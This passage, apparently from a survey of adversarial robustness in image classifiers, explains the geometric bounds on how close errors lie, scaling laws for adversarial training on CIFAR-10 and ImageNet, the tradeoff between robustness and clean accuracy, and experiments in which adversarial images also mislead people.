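The formula that guarantees a minimum distance for the smoothed classifier also sets a maximum distance for the classifier underneath. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start from a classifier that misreads a share μ of a picture's noisy copies. They use a theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which says that among all regions containing a given share of a Gaussian cloud, a region with a flat boundary has the fewest points close to it. The share of noisy copies within a distance r of an error is therefore at least

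Φ( Φ⁻¹(μ) + r/σ )

This reaches one half at r = −σΦ⁻¹(μ), so the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most that.

Suppose a classifier gets μ = 1% of noisy copies wrong, and the noise has standard deviation σ = 0.1. Then at least 9% of the noisy copies lie within 0.1 of an error, at least 37% within 0.2, and at least half within 0.23. For an ImageNet picture, the noise has a length of about 0.1 × 388 = 39, which is about 170 times 0.23. A classifier that is right on 99% of random changes of that length therefore still has an error within 0.23 of a typical noisy copy.

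A training method can raise this bound only by reducing errors in noise, and small reductions raise it only slightly. To allow a median distance of 0.5 at σ = 0.1, the error rate must fall from one in a hundred to about one in 3.5 million. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noise with σ = 0.15 and got 99.9% accuracy on noisy training pictures, but only 77.5% on noisy test pictures.

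The bound is compatible with the certificates, because it concerns the base classifier's errors near noisy copies, while a certificate concerns the vote at the original picture. The bound doesn't prove that the original picture has an error nearby, so Ford and colleagues rely on measurements for that. In several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, PGD found errors at roughly the distance expected from the error rate in noise if the boundary were flat. Adversarial training increased both the distance and the accuracy in noise. In one ImageNet example, the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda picture "miniature poodle". If the boundary were flat, the nearest such error would be 0.246 away, and PGD found one at 0.189. But an attack that could choose any wrong label found an error at only 0.024.

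These results suggest a quick way to test for gradient masking, by checking whether a defence improves accuracy in noise. Several defences that Athalye and colleagues had broken, including random resizing and padding, did not. The test isn't conclusive, because Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network withstood small perturbations without becoming more accurate in noise.

### Must errors lie close by in high dimension?

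Other researchers have applied similar geometry to the data themselves. Unlike the theorems about networks with random weights, theirs hold for every possible classifier, but only for certain data distributions.

In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), a team led by Justin Gilmer studied an artificial task in which the points lie on two spheres with the same centre, one for each class. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) gives the radii as 1.0 and 1.3. If errors cover a given share of a sphere, their average distance from the other points is greatest when they form a round cap. Even then, the distance is small in high dimensions. On a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, any one coordinate is typically about 1/√d, so a cap covering 1% of the surface begins only about 2.33/√d from the equator, near which most points lie. In 500 dimensions this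 is 0.10, and cutting the error rate to one in a million raises it only to about 0.21. The networks that Gilmer's team trained came close to the greatest possible average distance for their error rates.

By the theorem, a classifier with a small but nonzero error rate on this data will have errors near most points, but a classifier need not make errors at all. A boundary halfway between the two spheres separates them perfectly and leaves every point at least 0.15 from a mistake, and *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that learns a nearly perfect robust classifier for such data.

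Shafahi and colleagues, in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018), considered pictures as points in a cube, with every value between 0 and 1. If one region fills at least half the cube, the share of the cube more than an ℓ2 distance of ε from that region is at most

exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

For ε = 1, at most 0.7% of the cube lies farther than ε from a region that fills at least half of it, however many dimensions the cube has. With a thousand classes, at most one can fill more than half the cube, so for any other class, the rest of the cube is such a region. If the pictures of that class were spread evenly over the cube, at least 99.3% of them would be misclassified or within a distance of 1 of a point that gets a different answer. In an ImageNet picture, a change of that size, spread evenly, alters each value by two thirds of a brightness step.

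Real pictures are not spread evenly, so the theorem multiplies the 0.7% by U, the highest density of the class compared with an even spread, which can be enormous. If each of the 150,528 values stayed within half its range, U would be at least 2 to the power of 150,528, and the theorem would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 182, enough to change every value by almost half the range. Photographs are probably even more concentrated, since neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. The ℓ∞ version is weaker still. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* states that for large pictures this version gives no useful guarantee at any ε below 1, which is the whole brightness range.

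Smoothing results are evidence that the even-spread case doesn't describe photographs. If it did, then for nearly every class, no classifier could certify more than about 0.7% of the pictures at radius 1, but Carlini and colleagues certified 54.3% of ImageNet pictures at that radius. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls the result for spheres "a warning about geometry" and expresses doubt that it explains practical adversarial examples by itself. Ford and colleagues avoid the problem because the noise they add to real photographs is exactly Gaussian, but their bound applies only to the noisy copies.

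## How far larger training runs help, and where people fail too

Adversarial training doesn't provide a proof of robustness, but it withstands much larger ℓ∞ changes than smoothing can certify, and it improves as networks and training sets grow. Bartoldson and colleagues measured the rate of improvement on CIFAR-10, where their best network has a robust accuracy of 73.7% at the usual budget of 8/255. The best ordinary classifiers get nearly 100% of unaltered pictures right. A formula fitted to the training runs predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, after an impractical amount of computation. People shown the pictures that fooled the network also got many of them wrong.

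### A formula for robust accuracy

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, so the leading methods add artificial ones from image generators. Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight convolutional networks of one basic design, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on sets of 5 million to 100 million generated pictures. The networks saw almost every picture only once. Seven generator settings produced pictures of different quality, with Fréchet inception distances (FIDs) from 1.65 to 35.54. FID measures quality by comparing the statistics of generated and real pictures, and 0 is a perfect match.

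After each run they attacked the test pictures with 40 PGD steps and recorded the loss. They then fitted it to

L = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training pictures. The first term is the loss due to the network's limited size, and the second is the loss due to the limited number of pictures. E′ is the loss that would remain if both were infinite. The fit gave A = 6.69, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23, and picture quality enters through the other two constants:

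B′ = 9.89 × (1 + FID)^−0.28

E′ = 0.48 × (1 + FID)^0.16

Worse pictures therefore raise the final loss, however many of them there are.

The exponents α and β are small, so progress is slow. Doubling the number of weights shrinks the first term by only 15%, and doubling the number of pictures does about the same to the second. The best network had 366 million weights and trained on 500 million pictures, including repeats. With an FID of 1.65, the formula gives

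0.059 + 0.075 + 0.561 = 0.695

A second fit converts the loss, L, to accuracy as 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L. This gives a predicted accuracy of 73.6%, compared with 73.71% measured under AutoAttack. Doubling the number of both weights and pictures would take four times the computation and raise the prediction to 75.2%. With unlimited weights and pictures from the same generator, it would be 83.7%, and with unlimited pictures of perfect quality, 89.8%.

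Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that, even with perfect training images, training a network to match human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. Training their best network took a little over 10²¹ operations.

The extrapolation spans nine powers of ten, so it is uncertain. The formula predicted the losses for two generator settings left out of the fit, but it fitted poorly when the worst pictures were included. An alternative formula that handles those pictures puts the final loss at 0.52 instead of 0.48, which would lower the plateau to about 87%. The constants also describe only one family of networks, and a better design could have better constants.

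The formula helps divide a fixed amount of computation between the number of weights and the number of training pictures. It implies that the two should grow at about the same rate, and that the previous record holder, with 267 million weights, was too large for its training set. A network with 79 million weights, trained on more pictures with the same total computation, raised robust accuracy from 70.7% to 71.6%.

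### The best results by late 2026

Bartoldson and colleagues' 2024 network was still first on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking in April 2026. Bunzel lists 75.28% for MeanSparse, which adds an operation to that network, but this score is under AutoAttack alone. An attack that uses BPDA to get around the added operation lowers the score to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's score.

Some published results are higher than any in the ranking. The table compares them with the leading ranked models, at perturbation limits of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

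| Source | Data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025 | CIFAR-10 | 95.8% | 75.0% |
| Kai Wang, 2026 | CIFAR-10 | 91.9% | 76.4% |
| RobustBench's leading model | ImageNet | 78.6% | 59.7% |
| Kai Wang, 2026 | ImageNet | 78.0% | 60.6% |
| Zeyu Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024 | ImageNet | 83.9% | 71.0% |

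The largest advance is on ImageNet. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a vision transformer with a billion weights on more than a billion captioned pictures from the web. To reduce the computation, they did most of the training on shrunken pictures with two PGD steps, then a short stage on full-sized pictures with three steps. Training took about 12 times as much computation as the previous best model, and would have taken about 250 times as much without these shortcuts.

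This network was trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, but it also classified 70.4% of pictures correctly under ℓ2 changes of length 2 and 46.7% under ℓ1 changes of size 75. Both figures are about 13 points above the previous best for networks trained only against ℓ∞ attacks. Larger training runs can reduce the vulnerability to attacks measured in other norms, but they don't remove it.

Wu, Song and colleagues trained a vision transformer that reached 74.97% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 (*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, 2025). Lengthening the training from 2,000 to 10,000 passes raised its robust accuracy by 2.8 points.

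The highest CIFAR-10 figure is the least certain. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, replaced the last layer of existing robust networks with one that compares a picture's features with a typical example of each class. Those examples depend partly on the network's own guesses for the batch of pictures, which makes the output change abruptly and obscures the gradient. Wang therefore tested the method with attacks on two surrogates and with Square Attack. This is a reasonable adaptive test, but many earlier defences with obscured gradients passed their designers' tests and later failed tests by other researchers.

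### Why robust learning needs more data

Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues gave a theoretical reason for this need for data in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018). In their simplest model, each of two classes has a fixed pattern of +1s and −1s, one the reverse of the other, and every example is its class's pattern plus heavy Gaussian noise. They proved that a single labelled example can be enough for high ordinary accuracy, but that high robust accuracy can require, whatever the learning method, a number of examples that grows roughly with the square root of the number of input values.

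Suppose there are 10,000 values and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. A learner with one example uses it as a template and classifies a new input by the sign of its dot product with the template. The noise mostly cancels when the products are summed. For an input of the template's class, the score averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the answer is almost always right.

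An attacker limited to an ℓ∞ change of 0.5 can lower the score by 0.5 times the sum of the template's absolute values. Because the template is mostly noise, that sum is about 40,700, so the attack lowers the score by about 20,000 and nearly always succeeds. Averaging ten examples gives a cleaner template, and the same attack then lowers the score by only about 7,500. The classifier is right about 99.5% of the time even under attack. The nine extra examples barely affect ordinary accuracy, but they remove most of the noise the attacker exploited.

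Experiments with photographs gave similar results. Wu and colleagues trained a smaller transformer for the same number of passes with different proportions of real and generated CIFAR-10 pictures. With only real pictures, it classified 56.9% correctly under PGD and 77.2% without an attack. When nine tenths of the training pictures were generated, these rose to 73.8% and 94.4%. On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues replaced a training set of 1.3 million pictures with one of 13 million without training for longer, and robust accuracy rose by 1.4 points. The gain was much larger when they also enlarged the network and trained for longer.

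*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested image encoders that had no adversarial training, using random changes of hue, saturation, contrast and brightness. The changes fooled a medium-sized encoder trained on 2 billion pictures 9.4% of the time, and a much larger one trained on 5 billion pictures 5.5% of the time. But random changes are a much weaker test than an attack.

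### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Robust networks usually do worse than standard ones on unaltered pictures. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that for some kinds of data this is unavoidable, no matter how much training data is available. Their example has two classes, labelled +1 and −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Many weak features are each very slightly correlated with the label.

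If 10,000 weak features each have a mean of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 1, their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01. The sign of that average gives the right class 99.9% of the time, so an accurate classifier should rely on the weak features. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 can shift the mean of every weak feature from +0.03 to −0.03, which makes the features look exactly like those of the other class. The same budget can't reverse the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

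No classifier can be highly accurate on both natural and attacked inputs in this setting. An attack on an input whose true label is +1 leaves its strong feature at +1 but makes its weak features look like those of class −1. The result is indistinguishable from a natural input of class −1 whose strong feature is wrong, as it is for 5% of that class. A classifier that gets those natural inputs right must therefore get the attacked one wrong. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with an ordinary error rate of δ has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ here, so one that is right 99% of the time on natural inputs can't exceed 19% accuracy under attack.

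Bunzel measured how much clean accuracy 186 robust models lose compared with ordinary ones. The table shows the average loss in percentage points, first relative to an ordinary network of the same or a similar design, then relative to the best ordinary classifier.

| Data and budget | Similar design | Best ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 7.6 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 3.5 | 7.7 |
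| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 17.5 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 8.5 | 17.9 |

The first column is the fairer measure of how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, since many of the robust models use older designs. About half of its comparisons use a related design because nobody had published the accuracy of the exact one. Only two robust models were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, each by 0.4 points.

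These averages include many old models, and the loss of clean accuracy is shrinking. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models under the ℓ∞ budget average 93.65% on unaltered pictures, 5.9 points below the best ordinary classifier. As Wang and colleagues scaled up their ImageNet training, clean and robust accuracy rose together, from 73.0% and 52.5% for their smallest network to 83.3% and 68.2% for one of the largest. This is compatible with Tsipras and colleagues' model, because a network with too little data or too few weights can improve on both measures before it reaches any limit.

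Combining networks can also recover much of the lost clean accuracy. RobustBench lists MixedNUTS, which mixes the outputs of an ordinary network and a robust one. On CIFAR-100, it has a clean accuracy of 83.1% and a robust accuracy of 41.8%, compared with 75.2% and 42.7% for the most robust single network.

The settings of adversarial training matter too. Wu and colleagues used a loss function with a weight, β, that sets how much training favours robustness over clean accuracy. Raising β from 3 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 94.4% to 93.1% and also slightly lowered robust accuracy, from 71.3% to 70.7%. Part of the usual drop in clean accuracy therefore comes from the training method, and there is little evidence yet of where the photographs themselves would set a limit.

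### Showing people the pictures that fooled the network

Bartoldson and colleagues' best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures under AutoAttack. Three members of the research group looked at all 2,629, first the attacked versions and then the originals. They worked at their own pace, chose one of the ten labels for each picture, and marked their confidence as low or high. OpenAI's GPT-4 also labelled the attacked versions.

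On average, the three people got about 64% of the attacked pictures right, and GPT-4 got 44%. If the people had also been right about the 7,371 pictures that the network classified correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would have been 90.46%. Their accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked pictures than on the originals, so they also misread more than a tenth of the originals, and not all of the remaining error comes from the attack.

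Bartoldson and colleagues separated hard pictures from spoiled ones by calling an attacked picture valid if at least two of the four people gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. They called the other 727 pictures, 7.3% of the test set, invalid. In 39% of these, the attack had added features of a bird, a deer or a dog, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. In the rest, no object was clear enough to identify reliably. Without the invalid pictures, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.5% and the people's estimated accuracy 96.5%.

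This undermines the usual justification for norm budgets, that a small enough change can't alter what a picture shows. A change of 8/255 evidently can alter what a picture of 32 × 32 pixels shows. If a horse has been changed to look like a dog, a network that answers "dog" may be right, so a perfect score would be the wrong goal. The same problem can affect training. In one example, ten PGD steps of the kind used in training turned a horse into something between a horse and a dog, and the network still had to learn it as "horse".

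Bartoldson and colleagues point out that the human figure of about 90% is close to the plateau in their formula. The agreement is suggestive, but it could be a coincidence. The test had only three participants, all from the same group, and the plateau depends on a long extrapolation. The attack also targeted the network, so the 90% figure doesn't measure how well people would withstand an attack designed for them. Against a more robust network, AutoAttack would produce different pictures, and perhaps more of them would be invalid. The comparison does establish that invalid pictures explain only a minority of the network's errors, since people would still be almost 17 points ahead of it on the same pictures.

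### How small a change can affect a person

Earlier experiments with other kinds of pictures had found weaker effects on people. Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), attacked an ensemble of ordinary ImageNet networks with a budget of 32/255. They showed people each picture for less than a tenth of a second, covered it with random patterns, and asked them to choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". People made more mistakes on the attacked pictures than on the originals or on pictures with the same perturbation turned upside down, so the loss of picture quality alone doesn't explain the effect. With enough time to look, people generally answered correctly.

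In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit. They showed people two altered copies of the same photograph and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, when neither showed a cat. Many participants felt they were guessing, but participants chose the copy the attack had pushed towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. This is a small bias in a forced choice, and it doesn't mean that anyone mistook the photograph for a cat.

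Whether a perturbation also misleads people depends heavily on the network used to make it. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), Guy Gaziv and colleagues added perturbations of limited ℓ2 norm to ImageNet pictures. Those made on ordinary networks left people's answers almost unchanged, while those of the same size made on adversarially trained networks often changed them and could steer people towards a category chosen in advance. Bartoldson and colleagues note that extra time may not help people recover the right answer in such cases.

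This is likely because adversarial training makes a network rely less on fragile patterns that people ignore. An attack then has to change the patterns the network still uses, many of which people use too. If so, under the same size limit, an attack on an ordinary network can add what looks like harmless texture, while an attack on an adversarially trained network can make the image look like a different animal.

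"Imperceptible" is therefore a poor description of a norm budget. Veerabadran and colleagues' participants were influenced by changes too faint to guide a conscious choice, while the deceptive CIFAR-10 pictures have visible changes that people accept as part of the scene. Whether a perturbation affects people depends on its direction as well as its size, as it does for networks. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude from this that the closer networks come to human robustness, the more useful they become to someone who wants to make pictures that deceive people.
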